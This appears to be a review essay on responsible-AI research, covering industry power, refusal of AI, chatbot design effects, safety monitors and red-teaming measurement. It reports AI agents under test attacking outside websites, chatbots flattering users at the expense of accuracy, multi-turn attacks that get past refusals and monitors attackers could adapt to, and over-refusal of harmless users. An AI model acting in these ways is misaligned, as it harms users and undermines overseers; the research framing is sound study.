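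*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into its supposed effects. For each one, it asks whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. One supposed effect is increased investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that growth more simply than talk of extinction does. It is also doubtful that the investment draws attention away from present harms, because more money could pay for work on both present and future ones. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but the three questions are fair ones to ask about any alleged distraction.

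Concern about safety can also lead to demands for control over companies. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face and government websites. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, responded by calling for legal oversight of how companies develop and test models before release. Their proposal would let public authorities oversee work that companies now do in private, though it would not break up any company. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of safety mainly builds trust in the industry.

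### Regulation as a decoy

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a United States Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license a limited number of AI developers and set safety rules. Technology executives had spent years calling regulation the enemy of innovation. Vertesi and colleagues explain the change by comparing Altman to railway owners who learned that an industry can benefit from laws it helps to write. An established company can afford a licence and a compliance department more easily than a newcomer. Vertesi and colleagues add that Altman first echoed President Biden's order on safe AI and later fell in line with President Trump's order to remove barriers to the industry.

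Vertesi and colleagues use two European laws to illustrate the difference between regulating products and regulating power. The AI Act regulates AI as a technology. In their view, it is based on the assumption that companies can correct complex social harms through better product design if the law forces them to, and it often lets companies assess their own risks. The Digital Markets Act instead identifies certain large companies as "gatekeepers" and restricts how they deal with other businesses. Vertesi and colleagues prefer this approach, though they note that the European Union also hopes to help its own companies build a rival AI industry. They also propose higher taxes on capital gains, stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to loopholes that let investors hoard wealth.

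Laws that regulate AI products cannot replace laws that regulate market power, or vice versa. Requiring chatbots to remind users that they are machines would not reduce the power of a company that owns a phone operating system. A rule that stops the company from favouring its own chatbot might help a small rival whose chatbot tells lonely teenagers that it misses them. The European Union has passed both kinds of law, so a legislature can evidently do both.

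### The argument in steps

Leaving aside the claim that critics actively help the industry, the core of the case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers, journalists, officials and the public have limited attention.
2. Work on the details of AI products takes attention that could go to the industry's ownership and finances.
3. Power that nobody examines keeps growing, and the people who hold it can undo improvements to products.
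4. People who want accountability should therefore concentrate on ownership and finance.

The history of RAI supports the third premise. Companies broke up their Responsible AI teams when commercial competition grew, and Google abandoned its promise not to build AI weapons. Researchers inside those companies couldn't make their improvements to products last.

The second premise is weaker, because attention doesn't move freely from one task to another. An engineer who stops improving a chatbot's drug warnings is unlikely to take up competition law instead. A conference, a newspaper or a parliamentary committee can change its agenda more easily, so the premise is more plausible for institutions than for individuals.

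Calling the industry's power unexamined is also an exaggeration. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who could choose three of 24 risks as their top concerns for the years to 2030. Centralisation of power ranked second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If everyone had chosen three at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%. Still, experts can worry about concentrated power without having the money, data or legal authority to investigate it.

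### What happened when governments bought AI

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, offers more concrete evidence for looking beyond the product. In 2025 it collected cases from schools, hospitals, farms, immigration and government services, and concluded that vendors overstate AI's benefits, that companies receive most of the gains, and that officials use AI to justify cuts they would otherwise have to defend in public.

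Michigan is one of the clearest examples. More than a decade ago, the state spent $47 million on an automated system to detect benefit fraud. The state accused more than 60,000 residents, and 70% of the system's determinations proved wrong. If that rate applied evenly to the people accused, about 42,000 were innocent. The errors became known because people realised they had been wrongly accused, went to court and attracted public attention.

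An early review would probably have caught part of this problem. A wrongful fraud accusation is a severe error, so the method in *AI Mismatches* would have called for excellent performance before launch. But a review of the software might not have covered Michigan's decision to look for people who were claiming too much rather than people who were receiving too little. A perfectly accurate fraud detector would have avoided false accusations, but it would not have helped anyone claim what they were owed.

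The AI Now Institute cites a TechTonic Justice report, which found that AI used to make decisions about poorer people hardly ever makes benefits or other opportunities easier to get. Hello Baby, the Allegheny County system that offers help to families with newborns, is an exception. It suggests that a public agency can choose a better purpose for AI without waiting for changes in who owns the technology. The institute's collection is a selection of failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI in public services goes wrong.

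### The case for refusal

If a system's purpose is wrong, rejecting it may be better than improving it. In *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, Paris (2026) argues that AI will become unavoidable only if enough people go along with it. Paris contends that investors profit from promises about the future, while ordinary people pay for the energy and water and may lose their pensions if the boom collapses. Paris proposes that people refuse to use AI, withdraw investments from it, and support cooperatives and workers' groups that direct technology themselves.

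Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, apply the argument to RAI's vocabulary. They call "responsible" use an untenable middle ground, because people who defend it end up defending the companies that sell the technology. They propose that people stop treating all AI as one thing, so that a historian can use software that turns scanned pages into text without having to defend chatbots. They also want people to ask what need a tool would meet and how else they could meet it. RAI researchers ask similar questions when they judge an idea before building it, so refusal and careful design are closer than the rhetoric suggests.

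Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025), in *Irresponsible AI*, accept that technical fixes and regulation are important, but think these measures cannot overcome the large technology companies' drive for growth. They advise researchers to consider turning down those companies' money and collaborations, joining worker-owned start-ups and, above all, forming unions.

Refusing an AI system outright has sometimes worked. In 2018 the school district of Lockport, New York, used a $4 million state grant to buy a face-recognition system, supposedly to prevent shootings. The teachers' union had no part in the decision. The system mistook broom handles for guns so often that the district had to switch off its weapon detection. Better software might have fixed the errors, but opponents didn't want the cameras at all. According to the AI Now Institute, they defeated the system through community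 organising, lawsuits and lobbying for legislation, and in 2023 the state banned face recognition in schools. Districts elsewhere continued to buy such systems.

The opponents in Lockport succeeded by acting together and getting a law passed. Refusing alone achieves much less and is sometimes impossible. People who claimed benefits in Michigan, for example, could not ask the state to judge them without its software. Paris calls for mass organising but also presents simply saying no as an option, which is realistic for a search engine but not for a benefits office.

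Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the American left has given up its part in the debate to the right by dismissing AI as something to mock or ignore. His criticism doesn't apply to the people who campaigned in Lockport, who engaged closely with the technology to stop it. It applies better to critics such as Paris, who still calls AI "a product that barely works". That is no longer a sound reason to refuse it. The objections about cost, consent and power don't depend on AI working badly, and may grow stronger as it improves.

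### Testing the claim of displacement

Design work displaces structural reform only if there would be more reform without that work. The best evidence that such displacement can happen comes from environmental policy. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes that companies had adopted. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

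That condition may be easier to meet in AI than in most industries, because only a few companies build the leading LLMs. If they all adopted the same modest safeguards, demand for strict chatbot laws might well fall. It is less clear that demand for antitrust action would fall too. The environmental programmes addressed the same problem as the regulations, but a safer chatbot does not remedy a monopoly. Announcing a safeguard might even increase demand for regulation, by alerting people to a danger they hadn't considered.

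Research on AI itself counts against the idea that worrying about one thing makes people worry less about another. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed headlines to 10,800 people across three experiments. Some headlines warned of catastrophe, while others described present harms or benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a result about individuals leaves open how institutions set agendas, distribute funding and decide what to regulate, and Vertesi and colleagues are mainly concerned with institutions.

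Concern about a product may also bring people into politics. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the messages describe nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. A parent whose child came to depend on a chatbot might start by asking for a safer product and go on to ask why the company could release it unchecked. But the researchers measured responses to messages, not how many people go on to ask that second question.

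Researchers could test displacement more directly. They could tell some people that one company had made its chatbot safer, tell others that every major company had done so, tell a third group nothing, and then ask all of them about antitrust enforcement and taxes on investors. To study institutions, they could count the hearings, grants and investigations devoted to ownership before and after a country passed a major design law, and compare the trend with a similar country that had no such law. A drop only in the country with the law would support the displacement claim. If attention to ownership held steady or rose in several such comparisons, the claim would be false, at least as a general rule.

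The wider theory is harder to refute because it can fit almost any event. In this account, companies that resist regulation are protecting their power, and companies that ask for it are using a decoy. New competitors may disrupt the network, or the network may absorb them. The theory is therefore useful for suggesting where to look but weak as evidence of what caused what. Vertesi and colleagues also write that they don't wish to denigrate the research they criticise. Their case gives researchers good reason to study ownership more, but it doesn't establish that work on products holds reform back.

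### Why repair need not wait

Structural reform is slow, and people are using these systems now. An antitrust case can last for years, while a tenant who gets the wrong court deadline from a chatbot could lose their home this month. Even a successful case might leave several smaller companies selling chatbots with the same fault, which someone would still have to find and fix.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who directs Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR), wants both kinds of work. According to the abstract of his FAccT keynote (CNTR, 2025), he said that the demand for structural critique "must coexist with the need for operational pathways", or practical ways to act. Some researchers already combine them. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) connects the chatbot format with harm to workers, marginalised groups and the environment,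 then discusses alternative designs and public policy. A researcher who works this way can study both subjects by treating a design fault as evidence about the company's incentives.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer another alternative to refusal. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, expect superintelligence to overcome those obstacles. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and insist that technology adapt to them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, and conclude that institutions need reform.

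Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether regulators could make testing faster, perhaps with more computer simulation. Enthusiasts who ignore the trials may miss this question, as may defenders of current arrangements who think the trials settle the matter. Kapoor and colleagues also want society to become more resilient, so that safety doesn't depend only on models working safely. They criticise bans on AI legal advice, which would protect the housing charity's tenants from a chatbot's mistakes but might leave those who can't afford a lawyer with no advice.

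Their argument answers refusal better than it answers Vertesi and colleagues. They show how a public body could change to use AI well, but their four guiding theses don't cover who should own the technology. A health service could reform its drug trials and still depend on a single supplier that raises its prices or withdraws its model. Preventing that would take competition law or public alternatives, and the health service would need its own tests of the model in the meantime.

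## Whether design changes reduce harm in actual use

A health service testing a chatbot wants to know whether a safer design leaves fewer patients worse off. Most evidence on design measures something easier, such as whether graders prefer the replies. The Notre Dame participants, for instance, rated chatbot designs they had only read about, and OpenAI's reviewers compared safe completions with refusals by reading text. The table ranks four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, by how much each can show about harm to users.

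| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | How a model answers a fixed set of prompts | Whether anyone asks such things or acts on the answers |
| Simulated users | How replies change over a conversation | How real people would respond |
| Company figures from deployment | How often replies to real users break the company's own rules | What happened to those users afterwards |
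| Randomised trials with people | Whether a design changed what people felt, believed or did | Effects that are rare or slow, or that occur in other groups |

Trials work best for effects that many users share, such as attachment to a chatbot. For rare events, a company's own data is more useful. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, a trial of 2,000 people would include about three who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, too few to compare two designs, whereas the company could study thousands of conversations with such signs.

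### Human-likeness and dependence

In a four-week randomised trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned participants to use text, a neutral ChatGPT voice or a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, lists the outcomes the team planned to compare: loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

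People who used the voice versions at first seemed less lonely than people who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used ChatGPT more also tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end of the trial, whichever version they had. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. And because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether participants would have been better off without it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which draws on the same trial and on shorter live conversations, concludes that emotional support from a chatbot shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose to seek it from one.

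A voice differs from text in many ways, so this was a rough test of human-likeness. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed the chatbot's manner more precisely. An LLM represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The team, based mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, found a pattern in those numbers, called a steering vector, that made the open model Llama-3.1-70B more "relationship-seeking". The model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user. The team could then add or subtract as much of this pattern as they liked:

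new activation = original activation + λ × steering vector

The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, is most sociable at 1, and is cold and formal at −1. The team randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and asked them to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the settings above 0 with those below 0.

| Outcome | Effect of the relationship-seeking versions |
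|---|---|
| How engaging the first conversation was | 11 points higher out of 100 |
| How engaging the twentieth conversation was | 4 points higher |
| How helpful the chatbot was | No clear difference (0.2 points) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health | No difference (0.00 standard deviations) |
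| Social health | No clear difference (0.04 standard deviations) |

People became more attached to the sociable versions, even as they found them less appealing over time, but were no healthier or unhealthier as a result. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) likewise found no significant effect on social health or loneliness. Whether the plainer design reduces harm therefore depends on whether attachment is harmful in itself or leads to harm after more than four weeks. The best argument for the plainer design is that users lose little by it, since they found it equally helpful.

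Lowering λ doesn't always reduce attachment, however. Attachment was highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at 1, where the model's displays of emotion seem to have put people off. A company that toned down a very effusive companion could therefore make users more attached to it. But Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models and estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like their test model at λ = 0.28. Toning down a model like that should reduce attachment. At the coldest setting, λ = −1, 15.8% of people who chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings.

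The team also looked for signs of dependency, which they defined as wanting the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. Because 68% came to want the chatbot more and 41% came to like it less, about 28% would have done both if the two trends had been unrelated. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a relationship-seeking version than among those who used a relationship-avoiding one, or one extra case for every 23 people. When conversations were also about emotional topics, there was one extra case for every 11. These are not clinical diagnoses, and a product with millions of users might matter more for the few who are already vulnerable.

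Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, studied trust in chatbots. In their main experiment, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted for about four minutes with versions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, varied its response speed, wrote informally, showed empathy and asked friendly questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. Participants then played a game where they chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot.

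People wrote a quarter of a standard deviation more to the human-like version, but entrusted it with almost exactly the same number of points. The effects varied by country. Brazilians became more willing to use the chatbot again and said they trusted it more, while Japanese participants who got the human-like appearance without the sociable conversation showed the opposite pattern. These national differences are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

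Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that human-like design is not always risky and that rules should allow for cultural differences. Their evidence supports this for a short chat about food or other everyday topics, but not for regular conversations over several weeks, where Kirk and colleagues found effects on attachment. Schimmelpfennig's whole team did the work at Google, which sells chatbots, though anyone can check their conclusions against the conversations they published.

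### Flattery and warmth

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writers of 2,000 posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with those writers in 51% of cases on average.

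The team then ran three experiments in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. In the third, participants discussed one of their own real quarrels with a chatbot over eight turns. The last two columns compare people who got the flattering replies with people who got the other replies.

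| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply credited to a person or to AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The live experiment is the most useful for judging a design change because its flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading products did. The difference between the two groups is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a company could have achieved by making its chatbot less sycophantic. On seven-point scales, that difference was about one point for how right users thought they were and half a point for how willing they were to make amends.

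Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to either outcome in the first experiment, and neither did the label naming its author in the second. So to protect users from flattery, designers have to change what the chatbot tells people about their conduct. They can't expect a plainer style, or a reminder that a machine wrote the answer, to be enough. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest training chatbots to bring up the other person in the quarrel and that person's point of view, which the flattering replies were much less likely to mention.

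The harm caused by the flattery is less certain. The forum had judged the participant to be in the wrong in the imagined quarrels, but nobody had judged the real ones, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also recorded people's intentions straight after one conversation, and did not check whether they later made up with a friend. Still, they provide good evidence that a chatbot's agreement can change how people see their own behaviour.

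Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning models on replies rewritten to add reassurance and caring language. The rewrites were required to keep every factual detail the same, so the training examples should not have taught the models anything false. Even so, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they more readily agreed with users' mistaken beliefs. If a tenant tells a housing charity's warm chatbot how worried they are and it gives them the wrong court deadline, they are worse off than if a blunt chatbot had given them the right one.

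This is consistent with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that tone made no difference, because they varied the tone of replies while keeping the advice the same, whereas fine-tuning allowed both to change. A developer who makes a chatbot kinder should therefore retest its accuracy, especially on messages from distressed users. These tests graded answers and did not follow users, so they show a risk of harm but not how many people were harmed.

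### How chatbots handle distress

Developers have published before-and-after figures on how their chatbots respond to people in crisis. The most detailed are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes an update made with advice from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI measured the change in three ways, and the figures here are for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

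| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of difficult test conversations | Previous version of GPT-5 | Acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91% |
| OpenAI's estimate from real conversations | Before the update | 65% fewer replies that broke its guidelines |
| Clinicians' ratings of replies | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesirable replies |

The first result means that unacceptable replies fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%, which is close to the estimate from real conversations. The rough agreement between the methods is reassuring, but they share a weakness because OpenAI wrote the guidelines, chose the conversations and recruited the clinicians. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the topic. An outside check would need independent clinicians to grade a random sample of real conversations from before and after the update, without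 knowing which was which. Users' privacy makes this difficult, but a company could remove identifying details or ask users for permission.

Even a successful outside check would only confirm that the replies had improved by the clinicians' standards. A reply that gives a helpline number may meet every guideline and still leave someone feeling dismissed, a concern Ni and Yang raised about abrupt refusals. To learn whether the update helped, researchers would have to find out whether users called the helpline, told a friend or harmed themselves, which OpenAI's figures don't cover.

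### Harm that builds up over a conversation

A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request and still help with it bit by bit. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) uses "harm amplification" to describe conversations in which a chatbot enables malicious users to do more damage than they could alone. The chatbot might supply expertise a beginner lacks, or let one person run a fraud against hundreds of targets. The researchers adapted requests from existing safety tests into 432 malicious scenarios and 446 harmless ones that look suspicious. They then had one LLM play the user and another respond as the chatbot.

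They also built a remedy called TrajSafe, a small separate model that reads the conversation and passes private instructions to the chatbot. It can let the chatbot answer normally, have it ask what the user wants the information for, limit the content of the reply, steer the user towards a safer goal, or tell the chatbot to refuse. The team trained TrajSafe by trial and error, with a reward for each conversation:

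reward = ½ × (1 − harm) + ½ × restraint

Harm and restraint are both scored from 0 to 1. In a malicious conversation, TrajSafe scores 1 for restraint if it intervenes once or twice, and loses 0.3 for each further intervention. If a conversation ends with a harm score of 0.1 after two interventions, the reward is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. With four interventions, restraint falls to 0.4 and the reward to 0.65. In a harmless conversation, TrajSafe scores 1 only if it never intervenes. It therefore learns to intervene early and sparingly.

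The table shows results on 132 malicious and 146 harmless scenarios that the team had kept out of the training.

| Chatbot | Harmful when asked in one message | Harmful over several turns | Harmful over several turns with TrajSafe | Harmless users refused, without and with TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% | 86.4% | 9.9% | 8.9% and 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 42.4% | 0.8% | 21.2% and 21.9% |
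| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 14.4% | 0.8% | 12.3% and 15.1% |

All three chatbots were far less safe over a conversation than on a single message, so a developer who tested only single messages would have overestimated their safety. The safeguard TrajSafe removed most of the difference. For GPT-5-mini, the number of harmful conversations fell from 19 to 1 out of 132, while the number of harmless users it refused rose from 18 to 22 out of 146. Another safeguard reduced Llama's harm rate to 29.6%, but Llama then refused 55.5% of harmless users. TrajSafe increased Llama's response time by about a third.

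These results are promising because a company could add the safeguard without retraining its chatbot. Guo and colleagues also tried it on scenarios from an unrelated test, where it cut Llama's harm rate from 73.1% to 15.4%. But both kinds of user were software following a plan, and the chatbots were small or dated. As the team acknowledges, real attackers would learn how the monitor behaves and adapt. Its design also treats users as either malicious or harmless from the start, which doesn't fit someone who grows dependent on a chatbot over several months. TrajSafe also reads only one conversation at a time.

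### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also try to prevent misuse by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing cyberattack material reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

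Removing the training material lowered the new model's score by 9.5 points, only about a sixth of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. A model that understands software well can presumably work out much of what the missing material would have taught it. Moonshot's customers still received a far more capable hacking tool than before, though a safer one than it might have been without the removal.

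The test score doesn't measure actual attacks, so it is unknown whether fewer followed. A loss of 9.5 points would matter a great deal if the lost skills were the ones criminals need most, but very little if they could use another model instead. Unlike a filter, data removal can't be bypassed with clever prompts. However, Moonshot publishes its models for anyone to download, so a skilled user could restore some of the material through further training.

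### Why attack tests are hard to compare

Developers often support claims about misuse with red-teaming, in which people or software try to make a model produce harmful output. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A lower rate after a design change may mean that the model has become safer, but it may also mean that the testers received different instructions or scored the answers differently.

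In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They found that some told testers only to make the model behave badly, while others named a particular danger and set out detailed rules. They then adapted five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave each version to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attempts on five target models. Of these attempts, 20,812 produced usable results.

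| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

Changing the kind of danger named in the instructions to testers typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the model, which shifted them by 1.31. A company could therefore report a lower success rate after rewriting its instructions, without changing its model. Testers may also find few harms of a certain kind because nobody asked them to look for those harms.

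The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Feffer and colleagues did not add or remove them independently, so the five original sets of instructions may have differed in other ways that affected the results. The attacks also came from software rather than human testers, who might rely less on the wording or interpret it more freely.

Results also depend on how harm is scored. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. In many of the others, the scoring software in effect determined what counted as harm. One scoring method treats any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, so if a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, the method counts the joke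 as harmful.

Eight automated scorers evaluated the same 1,040 replies from two older Meta models, and one researcher labelled the replies by hand. A model's attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the scorer. Two scorers gave opposite results for which model was safer.

| Scorer | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
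| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The disagreement arose because the HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama-3's fake news stories and fake reviews, while OpenAI's software flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the researcher considered harmless. Of those 34, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A model that declined to discuss bombs could therefore look dangerous because its refusal used the word. Wan and colleagues point out that the hand labels are one person's judgement, but refusals are easy to distinguish from successful attacks.

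A before-and-after comparison is therefore convincing only if the testers use the same instructions and scoring both times, and a second scorer also finds an improvement. A difference of two or three points between models may mean very little. The fall in Llama's harm rate with TrajSafe, from 86.4% to 9.9%, is too large for scoring differences of this size to explain. Guo and colleagues also used one scorer to train TrajSafe and another to test it, so TrajSafe is less likely to have merely learned to get good scores from the scorer used in training.

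### Safer conversations, and more of them

Even a perfectly measured harm rate says little about the total amount of harm, which also depends on how much people use the product:

harmful conversations = harm rate × number of conversations

Suppose a company halves its chatbot's harm rate from 0.2% to 0.1% while monthly conversations triple from 100 million to 300 million. Harmful conversations rise from 200,000 to 300,000 a month. The company can truthfully say its chatbot is twice as safe, even as a hospital sees more people the chatbot has hurt. To reduce the total, the company would have needed to cut the rate below about 0.067%.

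Whether the redesign caused the extra harm depends on why use grew. If the number of conversations would have tripled anyway, the old design would have led to 600,000 harmful ones, so the new design prevented 300,000. If use grew because the chatbot seemed safer or friendlier, the redesign caused some of the extra harm. This distinction matters most for changes that also make a product more attractive. Human-like design led people to write more in the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, and safe completions were both safer and more helpful.

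More use can also bring more benefit, since some of the additional 200 million conversations might replace worse advice or none. A tenant who would otherwise have missed a court deadline gains from a chatbot that is right 99.9% of the time. Researchers judging the redesign therefore need to compare outcomes with and without it for everyone who could have used the chatbot, not only those who did.

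### A trial that would settle the question

No published trial has yet tested whether design changes reduce harm in a deployed chatbot over a long enough period to detect serious harm. A good trial would recruit adult volunteers who already use a popular chatbot. The company would randomly assign each volunteer one of four versions for a year: the current design, a less human-like one, a less flattering one, or one with both changes. All four would need to be versions the company could responsibly release. An outside team would hold the list of who got which version, register its plans in advance and publish the results whatever they were.

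The team would measure harm outside the chatbot. With participants' permission, it could use medical records to count emergency treatment for self-harm, overdose or poisoning. Surveys could cover loneliness, time with friends and whether people had made up after quarrels. The main result would be the share of people assigned to each group who were harmed, including those who stopped using the chatbot. This accounts for rising use, because a version that was safer per conversation but led people to talk to it far more would count as an improvement only if fewer people came to harm. The team would also ask whether participants used other chatbots, in case people who disliked the plainer version went elsewhere for flattery.

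Such a trial would have to be large. If 0.2% of people came to serious harm in a year under the current design, and a change halved that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 people with the change and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Researchers could test both changes on the same 47,000 people, because half of them would get each change. The trial would be more than 20 times the size of Kirk and colleagues' main trial, but would involve only a tiny fraction of a leading chatbot's users.

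A small study could test whether a chatbot is the right response to loneliness at all. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) provides a model. For two weeks, 296 first-year university students texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted another student chosen at random, or wrote a short journal entry. Texting Sam did not bring the same psychological benefits as texting another student, even though the team had based Sam's replies on research into good relationships.

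If fewer people in the larger trial were harmed in the groups with a changed design, and users in those groups had not simply moved to a riskier product, the change would have reduced harm in actual use. If people became less attached to the chatbot but just as many ended up in hospital, designers could still defend the change as respectful to users, but not as a way to prevent serious injury.

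## What leads a developer to adopt a safer design

Even if a year-long trial showed that a plainer, less flattering chatbot kept people out of hospital, the company that makes it could still sell the old version. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated less sociable versions of a chatbot as equally helpful but less engaging, and a company that depends on frequent use may lose money by making that change. Its staff might persuade it to accept that loss, or it might publish a promise and keep it. Otherwise the pressure has to come from customers, courts, legislators or the people its product has hurt.

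### Staff who see nothing to fix

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues followed one technology organisation between April and November 2023 as it tried to get all its teams to adopt RAI. They observed about 22 hours of work, mostly meetings and working sessions, and interviewed two members of the governance team and three data scientists.

The governance team provided templates, training and coaching, but few people outside the team took much interest. One data scientist filled in a design template but skipped the parts on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if they were mandatory, and another team completed them afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about a project's risks, a data scientist immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this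 project". Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. Staff who associate responsible AI with bias by race and gender may assume that it is irrelevant to a project that involves neither race nor gender, and so overlook privacy or safety. This is a guess based on one organisation, where the researchers could not record what people said.

A better checklist will not help much if staff think the subject is irrelevant. Nahar and colleagues therefore built software that writes short, alarming stories about the user's own project. In one, a maintenance system delays repairs to a building's accessibility lift because hardly anyone uses it, and a disabled employee is trapped for hours. The team tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI. It had advertised the study as being about how people evaluate machine-learning models,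 to avoid attracting only enthusiasts. Each participant looked for possible harms in their own project twice, first without stories and then with either ordinary LLM-written stories or more striking ones.

| Stories in the second task | Time on first task | Time on second task | New kinds of harm found in second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.31 |
| Striking | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.38 |

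One participant, who worked on software that generates code, began by saying of RAI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest". They spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. After reading the stories, they called them implausible but accepted that such a tool could work worse on code that isn't in English. The five participants who already cared about RAI showed no substantial difference whichever stories they read.

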